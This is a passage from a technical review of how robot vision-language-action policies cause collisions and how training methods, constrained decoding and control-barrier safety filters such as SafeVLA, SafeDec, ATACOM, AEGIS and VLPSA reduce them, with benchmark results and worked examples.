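RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents said staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". Both accounts can be true, because an operator can start a programmed kick by remote control. Neither describes an AI model choosing the kick, so the incident is weak evidence about VLAs. If the leg followed its programmed path, the failure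 was that nothing kept the boy out of that path or stopped the robot when he entered it.

NDTV also describes a robot that tripped and fell at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026, then kept kicking as the performers backed away. This fall is closer to the failures in the simulated tests because the robot lost its balance. NDTV says the crowd confused the robot, but does not establish whether a wrong command, uneven ground or something else caused the fall. Lim mentions that in March a G1 injured a child when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi.

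As with the kick, many deaths involving industrial robots happened when someone entered the path of a programmed machine, according to accident reports from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in federal records. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. In such cases the robot can follow its program exactly and still kill someone, so these deaths are weak evidence of how often AI models issue wrong commands.

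Surgical robots have a larger public record. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Unintended operation of instruments, the category closest to a low-level action error, appeared in 8.6% of the reports. But surgeons steer these robots, and hospitals do not report every event, so the figure does not apply to AI-controlled robots.

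### What incident records leave out

News stories and accident reports rarely include the robot's command log. Without it, even if a video shows the robot's arm hitting someone, investigators cannot tell whether the AI model issued a wrong command, the motors failed to follow a correct one, or an operator pressed the wrong button.

Incident reports also leave out near misses. If the cup passes 1 mm from the glass, nobody files a report, even though a slightly larger error would have broken the glass. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they could reveal a growing risk before anyone gets hurt.

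The number of hours that the robots operated is often missing too. Without it, researchers can't calculate an injury rate, and more incidents may only mean that more robots are in use. For surgery, researchers can estimate the number of operations, which let Alemzadeh and colleagues calculate about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures. The news reports on the humanoid incidents give no comparable figure.

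Companies' success rates don't show how often robots collide with things. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, 40 of 1,000 attempts would fail, perhaps because the robot dropped a part without hitting anything. Some of the 960 successful attempts could still include a collision, as happened with Agarwal's physical arm. Estimating the collision rate requires counting collisions in every attempt, and even after 300 attempts without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%.

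## Can a policy be trained to issue fewer unsafe commands?

Most VLAs learn by imitation, and the quantity they minimise in training does not depend on what an error would hit. Li and colleagues give this loss, which in words is:

loss = −(sum over all steps of log π(demonstrated action | observations, instruction)), averaged over the demonstrations

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared distance from the demonstrated action. A 5 mm error then adds 25 to the loss whether it happens in open space or beside a glass, and whether it points towards the glass or away from it.

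Suppose one policy is 2 mm off at each of 1,000 steps. Another is 1 mm off at 990 steps but 15 mm off at the ten steps where the cup passes 10 mm from the glass. The first policy's mean squared error is 4 mm² and the second's is 3.24 mm², so the second has the lower loss even though it can break the glass.

### Training on safe demonstrations

Developers can keep this loss and change the training examples. For LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues had people specify only a few key poses for each task, such as the grasp and the release. A motion planner that knew the exact position of every obstacle then filled in collision-free paths. This took 1.8 minutes of human effort per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by hand. The benchmark's fairly low collision rates came from policies trained on these demonstrations.

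The researchers then changed the easiest table-obstacle scenes in several ways and tested π0.5 again without retraining it.

| Change to the scene | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 58.0% |
| Different surroundings | 2.0% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 3.3% | 56.7% |
| Noisy images | 3.3% | 58.0% |
| Different camera angle | 4.7% | 60.7% |
| Different starting posture | 4.7% | 60.3% |
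| Objects rearranged | 6.3% | 56.3% |

Rearranging the objects did more harm than introducing unfamiliar ones. But with the benchmark's usual 150 runs per level, 2.7% would be four collisions and 6.3% would be nine or ten, so part of the difference could be chance.

More training data helped only a little. On the hardest level with a hand in mid-air, training on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 cut the collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0% and raised the success rate from 48.9% to 51.3%. The planner, which had exact positions instead of camera images, succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided. Safe paths therefore existed in most of these scenes, but the policy often failed to find them.

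A small set of safe examples may not prevent even simple collisions. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), Tölle, Gruner and colleagues trained π0 on about 300 careful demonstrations of a Franka arm putting objects in a box. The arm still often hit the table when reaching for small fruit, and it knocked over obstacles in harder scenes. They argue that more data brings a policy closer to the demonstrator's behavior but never guarantees that the policy will stay within a limit.

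### Constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can take harm into account directly. The policy practises, usually in simulation, and receives a reward r for progress and a cost c for each unsafe event. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy that solves:

maximise J_r = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to J_c = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

E is the average over runs, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later events less weight, and b is the cost limit. To solve this, the training software combines both goals in a Lagrangian:

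L = J_r − λ × (J_c − b), with λ ≥ 0

The policy is adjusted to raise L, while λ works as a price on harm and changes after each batch of practice:

new λ = old λ + α × (measured cost − b)

If the limit is 2, the measured cost is 12 and α is 0.035, λ rises by 0.35. It keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit, then drops if the policy becomes safer than required. Developers therefore choose an acceptable amount of harm instead of guessing the right penalty in advance.

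Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a simulated mobile robot with an arm. The robot had to find an object in a house, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever it:

- collided or got stuck in a tight corner
- hit an obstacle that it had seen earlier but could no longer see
- disturbed fragile things near the object it was handling
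- made a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touched dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

The training started from SPOC, a policy trained by imitation, and ran for 15 to 25 million steps. For comparison, FLaRe trains the same starting policy by reinforcement learning for task success alone, and a variant of FLaRe subtracts the safety cost from the reward. The limit on safety cost was 20% of the level at which FLaRe had settled. The table gives each method's success rate and average safety cost per run in houses not used for training.

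| Method | Finding | Picking up | Finding and picking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a safety penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's total cost was 84% below FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often on each task. It also stayed fairly safe on tasks designed to be impossible, with an average cost of 2.2, compared with 14.6 for SPOC and 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept bumping into things.

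The practice scenes mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy the same way but in single rooms without the special hazards, the cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%. Changing only the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces at test time raised the cost on the pick-up task from 0.4 to 1.8, although these colours have no bearing on whether a movement is safe. The higher cost was still well below FLaRe's in ordinary scenes.

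These results provide little evidence about millimetre errors, because the robot chose from 20 fixed actions and its smallest arm movement was 2 cm, the whole gap between the cup and the glass. SafeVLA learned which movements to avoid, but the experiment could not test whether it would make fine movements more accurate. The researchers also ran the policy on a physical two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles effectively, but they gave no collision counts.

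Learning by trial and error also requires the robot to make mistakes, so most of this training happens in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the VLA with a world model, a network that predicts future video from the robot's actions. The VLA learns from safety penalties predicted from that video, which reduces the need for real mistakes.

### Why a limit on average cost allows rare, severe failures

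Suppose the limit is an average safety penalty of 2 per run. One policy lightly touches something twice in every run, with a penalty of 1 per touch. Another has 980 clean runs out of 1,000 but fails badly in the other 20, with a penalty of 100 each. Both average 2, so they are equally safe under this constraint.

SafeVLA's cost signal also leaves out severity, because scraping a door and knocking down a knife each add 1. In the test runs that Zhang and colleagues plot, no SafeVLA run had a cost above 10, and FLaRe's highest cost was about 35 times SafeVLA's. The rare disasters did not appear in that test, but the constraint does not rule them out. The researchers suggest weighting costs by severity and limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs. For the worst 5% of runs, that average would be 2 for the first policy in the example and 40 for the second.

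Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the sum of costs with the worst moment of a run. They train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of γᵗ × margin at time t)

The margin is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If the cup's clearance along the best available path is 20, 8, −3 and 15 mm, then V is the smallest value, −3 mm (ignoring γ). The policy learns only from the task reward in states where the critic estimates that it can stay safe, and only from the safety estimate in the others. This keeps the policy from becoming overly cautious in open space.

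ShieldVLA uses a vision-language model to score images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. It calibrates the scores using one safe-or-unsafe label per run, so nobody has to label each image. Averaged over five navigation and reaching benchmarks, ShieldVLA's safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. But the critic used in training is a learned estimate, and the strength of the safety training still depends on the average safety cost per run. The finished policy runs without the critic, so nothing checks its actions.

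### Removing unsafe actions from the model's choices

Constrained decoding applies rules while the model is choosing an action. Chatbot developers already use it to enforce output formats, by setting the probability of any token that would break the format to zero. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, adapted it to robots that navigate through buildings. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "always stay outside region A" or "stay out of region B until you have visited region C". Each decision then works as follows:

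1. The model gives a score to every available action, such as moving forward or turning.
2. A simple motion model predicts where each action would take the robot.
3. If the predicted path breaks a rule, the software sets that action's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The model chooses from the remaining actions.

A softer version only adjusts the scores, favouring actions that satisfy the rule by a wider margin. It leaves every action possible, in case the motion model is wrong. The researchers tested both versions on three navigation models in simulated houses, with 200 runs per result. They also tested a simple filter that replaces a forbidden action with a fixed safe one, such as turning on the spot. The table shows the range across the three models for the rule about avoiding certain regions.

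| Method | Runs that obeyed the rule | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72–77% | 82–82.5% |
| Fixed safe action | 100% | 72–78.5% |
| Hard decoding | 100% | 72.5–81% |
| Soft decoding | 83–93% | 76–83.5% |

Hard decoding completed slightly more tasks than the fixed safe action, probably because it kept the model's ranking of the allowed actions. The rule check took only about 10 microseconds per step.

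The method requires access to the model's scores, an approximate motion model, the robot's accurate position and rules that specify coordinates. In these tests, the software knew exactly where the forbidden regions were. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that such a guarantee holds only for the constraint and system model that someone has written down. The rules don't cover a child who walks into the room unless another system detects the child and adds a region. Random errors of 1 cm and 1 degree per step in the motion model reduced compliance only slightly. An error of 1 cm is small for a robot crossing a room, but it is half the available gap for an arm placing the cup.

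SafeDec suits models that choose from a short list of actions, but many VLAs output continuous numbers instead. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, 2026) applies constraints while such a model generates its action. On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed 81.6% of tasks, so at least 64% of runs must have completed the task without a collision. In tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, the unfiltered π0.5 did so in 18.3% of runs.

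### Keeping motion within permitted directions

ATACOM, which Tölle and colleagues added to two existing robot models, changes the action after the model has produced it. Engineers write each limit as a smooth function that must not rise above zero, for instance minus the distance between the gripper and the glass. ATACOM adds a variable for the remaining margin, which turns the inequality into an equation. The robot positions and margins that satisfy all the equations form a surface, and movement along that surface keeps every limit satisfied. The safe action has three parts:

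safe action = drift correction + error correction + B × model's action

The matrix B converts the model's action into movement along the surface. Near the glass, it removes motion towards the glass but lets the hand slide past. The drift correction accounts for changes in the limits that the action does not cause, and the error correction brings the robot back if a disturbance pushes it over a limit.

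ATACOM needs the robot's state, a model of how commands change that state, and a formula for every limit. Joint limits and the edges of the workspace are easy to write down. For other objects, the researchers outlined the obstacles by hand and used several depth cameras and image-segmentation software to build boxes around them. They also covered critical parts of the arm with virtual spheres, and ATACOM kept each sphere outside each box. ATACOM ran 60 times a second, while π0 supplied 15 actions a second, so ATACOM could adjust an action as the arm moved.

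Tölle and colleagues report that every run with ATACOM on the physical Franka arm was safe. Average success was similar to plain π0's. It was lower in the most cluttered task and higher in the easiest, because there the gripper no longer hit the table and lined up better with the fruit. Average completion time rose from 23 to 25 seconds, but picking up a ball beside a large box took 30 seconds instead of 23.

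Another test used Octo, also an open robot model, in simulated air hockey, where the arm had to strike a puck without leaving the table surface or exceeding its joint limits. Octo had learned from 500 safe demonstrations but still broke these limits heavily. With ATACOM, it broke none in 500 runs at each stage of training and scored about as often as without it.

The guarantee holds only if the boxes are correct. If the box around the glass is 2 cm out of place, ATACOM can let the cup hit the glass even though every equation is satisfied. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can list every limit in advance for a robot in an open-ended environment. The robot also has to touch the cup, so the software must not treat the cup as an obstacle.

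### What training adds to explicit constraints

A trained policy needs no list of obstacles or rules, and its safety training adds no computing time while the robot runs. It can also act before a limit is near, for example by approaching the cup from the side away from the glass. ATACOM would change the original approach only once the hand came close to the glass, which can leave the arm in an awkward position.

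The main objection is that training doesn't guarantee safe commands in situations unlike the training data. Hu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, with no mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. A trained policy is also harder to update with new rules. If a family wants the robot to stay out of the nursery, a developer can add that region to SafeDec's rules, whereas SafeVLA would need more training.

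Kapoor and colleagues tested the two approaches together, using SafeVLA's costs for fragile and dangerous objects. SafeVLA alone had an average cost of 0.205 and succeeded in 86.5% of runs. Adding soft decoding cut the cost to 0.060 with 86.0% success, and hard decoding cut it to 0.015 with 82.0% success. The cost remaining under hard decoding means the robot must still have broken safety rules in ways the motion model did not predict or the written rules did not cover.

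## Can unsafe commands be corrected before they reach the motors?

A safety filter is software between the AI model and the motors. It changes a command as little as possible to keep the robot within set limits, and it doesn't require retraining the model. Many filters for VLAs use a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. These filters limit how fast the function's value can fall.

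### The barrier condition in one dimension

Suppose the cup is moving straight towards the glass, and the software has to keep them at least 2 cm apart. The barrier function is:

h = distance − margin

The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, in proportion to how much of it is left:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. If the glass stands still, h falls at exactly the speed at which the cup approaches, so the condition becomes:

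approach speed ≤ α × h

At a distance of 5 cm, h is 3 cm. With an α of 10 per second, the cup may approach the glass at up to 0.3 m/s. If the VLA commands 0.5 m/s, the filter sends 0.3 m/s instead. It doesn't change a command of 0.2 m/s or a movement away from the glass.

The speed limit falls as the cup gets closer. If the cup always moves at the limit, h shrinks by about 63% every tenth of a second, so the cup slows continuously and never crosses the margin. With a larger α, the cup can stay fast for longer and brakes harder at the end.

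In practice, the filter checks the condition only at intervals. At 20 checks a second, a cup moving at 0.3 m/s travels 1.5 cm between checks, half of the remaining 3 cm. With an α of 30 per second, the limit would be 0.9 m/s, and the cup would travel 4.5 cm before the next check, overshooting the margin by 1.5 cm. To prevent this, α times the interval between checks must be at most 1.

If the obstacle is moving towards the cup, its speed has to be subtracted from the limit. If a person's hand approaches at 1 m/s when h is 3 cm, the limit becomes 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 m/s, so the arm has to back away at 0.7 m/s or more.

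### The nearest permitted command for a whole arm

A real arm moves in many directions and has many points that could hit something. The filter sets one barrier condition for each protected point, then searches for the permitted command closest to the one it received. In the version by Wilkinson and colleagues, leaving out one term, the search is:

minimise ‖v − v*‖², subject to ∇hᵢ · (Jᵢ v) + ∂hᵢ/∂t ≥ −α hᵢ for every point i

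- v is the set of joint speeds sent to the arm, and v* is the set requested.
- Jᵢ is the Jacobian for point i, so Jᵢ v is the velocity of that point.
- ∇hᵢ is the direction in which h rises fastest, usually away from the obstacle.
- ∂hᵢ/∂t is the change in h caused by the obstacle's own movement.

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a squared quantity within limits that are linear in v. Standard solvers can handle one this size in about a millisecond. If the requested command already meets every condition, the solver returns it unchanged.

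Which safe command is "closest" to the original depends on whether the software measures the change at the joints or at the hand. The two-link arm from the section on joint limits, with its elbow bent by 60 degrees, needs 2 rad/s at the elbow and 1 rad/s at the shoulder to move its hand outward at 0.5 m/s. If an obstacle ahead limits the outward speed to 0.3 m/s, the smallest change in joint speeds is to slow the elbow to 1.2 rad/s and leave the shoulder alone. The hand then veers sideways at 0.35 m/s, as it did when the software clipped a single joint. If the software instead minimizes the change in hand velocity, it slows both joints and the hand keeps moving straight outward.

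Wilkinson and colleagues measure the change at the joints, but the term omitted above pulls the hand back towards the VLA's planned path. The barrier conditions take priority whenever they conflict with this term.

### When the estimated distance is wrong

The filter uses an estimated distance. Suppose the camera estimate puts the glass 2 cm farther away than it is, with the same margin and α.

| Estimated distance | Permitted approach speed | True distance |
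|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.8 m/s | 8 cm |
| 5 cm | 0.3 m/s | 3 cm |
| 3 cm | 0.1 m/s | 1 cm |
| 2 cm | 0 | 0 |

The filter meets its condition in every row, but the cup still ends up against the glass because the 2 cm error uses up the whole margin. The guarantee therefore applies only to the estimated scene, which may differ from the real one.

If the error is larger than the margin, the cup is still moving when it reaches the glass, at up to α × (error − margin). A 5 cm error allows contact at 0.3 m/s, well above the 0.17 m/s limit in the earlier example for a hand trapped against the table.

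Errors of this size occurred in Agarwal's simulated tests. The estimated centre of a stationary obstacle was off by a median of 20.8 mm, and for moving obstacles tracked by camera the error was about 48 to 50 mm. When Agarwal shifted the estimated position by 25 mm, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions, and with a 50 mm shift it kept 73%. The loss was gradual, probably because the estimated shapes are somewhat larger than the real objects.

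Hu and colleagues state the same limitation in their safety theorem, which guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the estimated shapes fully enclose both. But before fitting a shape to the obstacle, their software discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as outliers, which can cut off a real part of the obstacle, such as a handle.

### Four filters on the same obstacles

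AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, protects only the gripper. At the start of a run, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and a detector finds it in the camera images. The software then uses depth readings to fit an ellipsoid around the object. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and h measures the gap between the two.

Agarwal's multi-link shield keeps most of this design but covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, three of them along the forearm. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected. To follow a moving obstacle, the shield tracks small patches of the camera image and shifts the obstacle's ellipsoid after every five commands (four times a second).

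The attention-guided filter by Park and colleagues reads one of π0.5's attention heads to determine which object the robot is about to approach. It treats all other objects as obstacles and updates their positions for every command. If the attention signal is unclear, the filter treats the target as an obstacle too, which is cautious but can block the grasp. Like AEGIS, the filter protects only the gripper.

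VLPSA, by Wilkinson and colleagues, protects the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero at every obstacle surface and positive in between, so it can serve as h for a scene of any shape. The filter then applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm's surface. When the gripper closes on an object, the software adds points around that object.

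Smaller cells make the map more accurate but slower to update. With 1 cm cells throughout a workspace 2.4 m across, each update took 262 milliseconds. VLPSA uses 3 cm cells for most of the workspace and 1 cm cells around the task, which cut the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

The table gives each team's own results for π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, the simulated benchmark with stationary obstacles near the robot's path.

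| Filter | Collisions without → with the filter | Safe success without → with the filter | Computing time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 82.9% → 31.1% | not reported | 0.4 ms |
| Multi-link shield | 83.4% → 27.0% | 15.1% → 51.7% | 2.2 ms |
| Attention-guided | 82.3% → 27.4% | 15.8% → 56.8% | 49 ms |
| VLPSA | 76.9% → 8.8% | 18.3% → 52.1% | 8.5 ms |

The computing times are not directly comparable, because the attention-guided filter's 49 milliseconds include finding every object in the image, while the figures for AEGIS and the multi-link shield exclude perception. Even so, 49 milliseconds leaves almost no slack for a robot that receives a command every 50 milliseconds.

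The collision rules also differ, so tests that ran two filters under the same rules are more informative. Agarwal found that AEGIS collided in 30.8% of runs with stationary obstacles, close to the multi-link shield's 27.0%. In the tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, AEGIS collided in 27.0% of runs and VLPSA in 8.8%.

VLPSA had far fewer collisions than AEGIS but did not complete more tasks safely. It finished the task without a collision in 52.1% of runs, compared with 54.4% for AEGIS on the same runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of runs that avoided a collision but failed the task was 4.8% with no filter, 18.6% with AEGIS and 39.1% with VLPSA. For a robot working near people, an unfinished task is usually better than a collision, but a robot that leaves more tasks unfinished needs help more often.

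VLPSA did worst on tasks where the target object varies. It cut collisions there from 73.2% to 5.8%, but task success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Success without a collision still rose from 20.8% to 38.2%, because many of the unfiltered successes had included a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the filter divert the arm from its path, after which the VLA tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

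### Wrist, forearm and held objects

A filter that protects only the gripper can let the forearm sweep the glass off the table. Agarwal compared gripper-only protection with the five-ellipsoid version, using the same perception and controller. With the system's own perception, covering the wrist and forearm cut the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2% but did not significantly change task success or safe success. With exact obstacle positions from the simulator, the collision rate fell from 21.9% to 14.4%.

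Protecting held objects made a larger difference in the VLPSA tests. A filter that protects the arm but not the cup it is holding leaves only enough room for an empty gripper, so the cup hits the glass. Without protection for the held object, VLPSA's collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3% and its safe success rate fell from 52.1% to 38.0%. On the long tasks, where the robot moves several objects in turn, the collision rate rose from 6.0% to 31.0%. Most collisions on this benchmark involve the hand or what it is holding, so the test provides little evidence of how much protecting the elbow and upper arm helps.

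### Moving obstacles and physical robots

Filters that locate an obstacle only once lose most of their value when it moves. Park and colleagues simulated such a filter by giving it the obstacle's exact starting position. In their moving-obstacle tests, the robot collided in 70.8% of runs on average with this filter, only slightly less than the 76.3% without any filter. The attention-guided filter, which updates every position as the robot moves, cut collisions to 26.9% and raised safe success from 21.4% to 55.8%.

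The multi-link shield cut the average collision rate across Agarwal's six types of obstacle movement from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the average safe success rate from 29.4% to 50.4%. The collision rate with AEGIS, which also fixes the obstacle's position at the start, was 35.7%. When only recorded contact between robot and obstacle counted as a collision, the shield cut the rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

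There is less evidence from physical robots. On the SO-101 arm, the multi-link shield cut the number of runs with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, although the person carrying the obstacle could not repeat the movement exactly. The shielded arm completed 11 placements and the unshielded arm completed 13.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a Franka arm in two tasks with two obstacle layouts each. They report that the unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but they show this on video and give no counts. Wilkinson and colleagues ran VLPSA on a similar arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. In one continuous run, the arm moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and h stayed positive throughout. This shows the method can run fast enough on real hardware, but a few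 demonstrations cannot establish a collision rate. Park and colleagues tested only in simulation.

### Why collisions remain

The software sets no barrier condition for an obstacle missing from its map. AEGIS and the multi-link shield each guard against a single named object, so if the name is wrong, they don't guard against the real hazard. This happened in 6 of 624 runs when Agarwal let a vision-language model choose the name. VLPSA maps everything its sensors detect, but an object hidden behind a box does not appear on the map. The software also has to discard readings very close to the arm's surface, or the arm would try to avoid itself. As a result, it misses any obstacle that starts out in that zone.

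VLPSA's protection assumes that a held object stays fixed in the gripper, but objects can slip. To allow for small movements, the software enlarges the protected volume by the largest expected shift. If the cup tilts further than that, its rim sticks out of the protected volume and can hit the glass even though every condition is still satisfied.

Obstacles can also move between updates. On the physical arm, VLPSA refreshed its map 40 times a second, and a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 2.5 cm between refreshes. The multi-link shield updates every quarter of a second, in which time the same hand covers 25 cm. For the slow obstacles in Agarwal's benchmark, updating more often than every 20 commands did not help, because errors in locating the obstacle mattered more than the interval. Collision rates stayed between 22.8% and 24.8% whether the shield updated after every command or after every 20,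 but reached 28.4% when it updated after every 40.

Repeating the full detection was worse than tracking. With stationary obstacles, repeatedly refitting the shape raised collisions by 8.8 percentage points compared with keeping the first estimate, because the estimated shape changed from image to image.

Even with a perfect map, the filter works only if the arm moves as the filter assumes. In the one-dimensional example, an arm moving at 0.3 m/s has to slow down at 3 m/s² to follow the limit. An arm that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 4.5 cm to stop, so it overshoots the margin by 1.5 cm. The filters that correct hand movements have a related problem, since a separate controller determines how the elbow moves. Agarwal's shield predicts the forearm's motion from a simple rule that the simulated arm's controller does not follow exactly.

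### When no command is permitted

Standing still always satisfies the conditions if the arm starts outside every margin, no obstacle moves and no estimate changes. The conditions can conflict when something moves or an estimated position jumps. Suppose the cup is between the glass and a wall, with h at 1 cm on each side and α at 10 per second, and a person slides the glass towards the cup at 0.3 m/s. The condition for the glass requires the cup to retreat at 0.2 m/s or more, but the condition for the wall allows only 0.1 m/s, so no command satisfies both.

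In such a case, the multi-link shield executes the VLA's original command and logs the event. That command must break at least one condition, because the solver found no command that meets them all. The arm therefore loses its protection when the conditions are hardest to meet. Agarwal names safe fallback behaviours as future work.

The attention-guided filter sends a zero-movement command instead. This is usually better, but the arm still travels some distance before it stops, and once stopped it cannot avoid an approaching object.

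The robot needs a safer fallback ready in advance, so the filter would permit a command only if the arm could still carry out a backup manoeuvre afterwards, such as braking or retreating, without a collision. If the next command fails this test, the arm carries out the last backup manoeuvre that passed. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) describes two established ways to calculate the states from which the robot can stay safe. Backup control barrier functions build the safe region around a specific backup controller, while Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the states from which the robot can stay safe even if everything else moves in the worst possible way.

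Both need reliable limits on how hard the arm can brake, how wrong the sensors can be and how fast an obstacle can move. The backup manoeuvre must also keep the gripper closed, or the robot may avoid hitting the glass but drop the cup on it.

### Pushing the policy into unfamiliar states

A filter can also make a task fail by moving the arm into states unlike those in the VLA's training data, where the VLA's errors may compound. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the arm over an obstacle to a height rare in the demonstrations. The VLA then behaved erratically and did not return to its goal. With AEGIS active, success on the long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, although average success across all tasks rose.

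Unfamiliar states explain only some of the failures. Others occur because the filter is designed to make the smallest possible change to each command and doesn't plan a path around obstacles. If the VLA keeps commanding a movement straight at a box, the filter slows the arm to a stop in front of it. The arm stays there because going around the box would require a large change to the command.

The VLA also does not receive the filter's corrections until it computes its next action chunk, so any displacements left in the current chunk start from the wrong position. Researchers have tried two main ways to address these problems. One keeps the arm on its planned path, and the other corrects the path while the model is still generating it.

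### Braking along the planned path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, propose a filter that changes the arm's speed but never its path. The software first turns the VLA's action chunk into a smooth trajectory through all the target positions. It then repeats these steps up to 1,000 times a second:

1. Assume that the arm continues for one more step and then brakes along the same path.
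2. Calculate the whole region that the arm could occupy until it stops.
3. Calculate the region that the person could reach in that time, allowing for measurement errors, sensor delay and the person's maximum speed.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, let the arm continue.
5. If they do, carry out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

For tasks that involve touching a person, such as a handover, the filter allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

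The researchers compared this filter with one based on control barrier functions. A Franka arm had to put red blocks in a box while a person took the green ones from the same table. The policy succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with the path-following filter, 43% with the barrier filter and 77% without a filter. Plots of the arm's movement show that the barrier filter pushed it into areas the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy often failed to recover.

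The physical tasks also included taking blocks from a person's hand and feeding a dummy face with a fork. Across all the tasks, the success rate averaged 80% with the path-following filter and 79% without it. Every run without the filter broke a safety condition, while none did with it. The conditions are strict, however, because a moment counts as unsafe if the person could reach the moving arm before it stops, even if the two never touch.

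The gap was larger in simulation, where the path-following filter succeeded in 69% of runs and the barrier filter in 4% across three tasks with a moving obstacle. With the path-following filter switched off but its trajectory software still running, the success rate was 70%, so the braking barely reduced it. A standard controller without any filter reached 91%. Much of that difference came from the most precise task, probably because of small errors in converting hand movements to joint angles.

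Different obstacles explain much of the gap between this 4% success rate and the SafeLIBERO results, in which barrier filters raised task success on average. A person's hand soon leaves the arm's path, so the arm can wait and then continue, but it has to go around a stationary milk carton. A filter that never leaves the planned path would stop in front of the carton until time ran out. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

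*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) raises the same objection and changes the training instead. Its developers train the VLA on demonstrations that reach the same goal by different paths, so that the model can continue after a filter pushes it off one of them.

### Correcting the chunk during generation

English applies the barrier condition while the model is still refining an action chunk from noise. After each refinement step, the software adds up the movements in the unfinished chunk to predict the gripper's next ten positions. If any of them would break the condition, the software takes under a millisecond to calculate the smallest change to the whole chunk that prevents this. The model then refines the corrected chunk, so it can adapt the rest of the movement to the correction.

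This lets the arm start to turn while the obstacle is still some way off. An ordinary barrier filter checks only the next command, so it tends to intervene late and sharply.

English compared the method with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, in a version of the test where the gripper moves but does not rotate.

| Measure | No filter | AEGIS | Correction during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
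| Task success | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
| Task success, long tasks | 35.8% | 43.8% | 76.8% |
| Average number of steps per run | 278 | 262 | 300 |

The long tasks provide the best evidence that the new method helps the policy stay in familiar situations. On these tasks, AEGIS and the new method avoided collisions at similar rates (79.6% and 82.5%), but the new method, which lets the model adapt to each correction, had a far higher task success rate.

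The comparison is not entirely fair. English's software received exact obstacle positions from the simulator. The AEGIS figures match those that Hu and colleagues published, and their filter had to locate the obstacles from camera images, so some of the difference may come from perception. English's method also protects only the gripper, and it did worse than AEGIS on some tasks. On one, it avoided collisions in 46% of runs, compared with 78% for AEGIS, possibly because the ellipsoid did not leave enough clearance.

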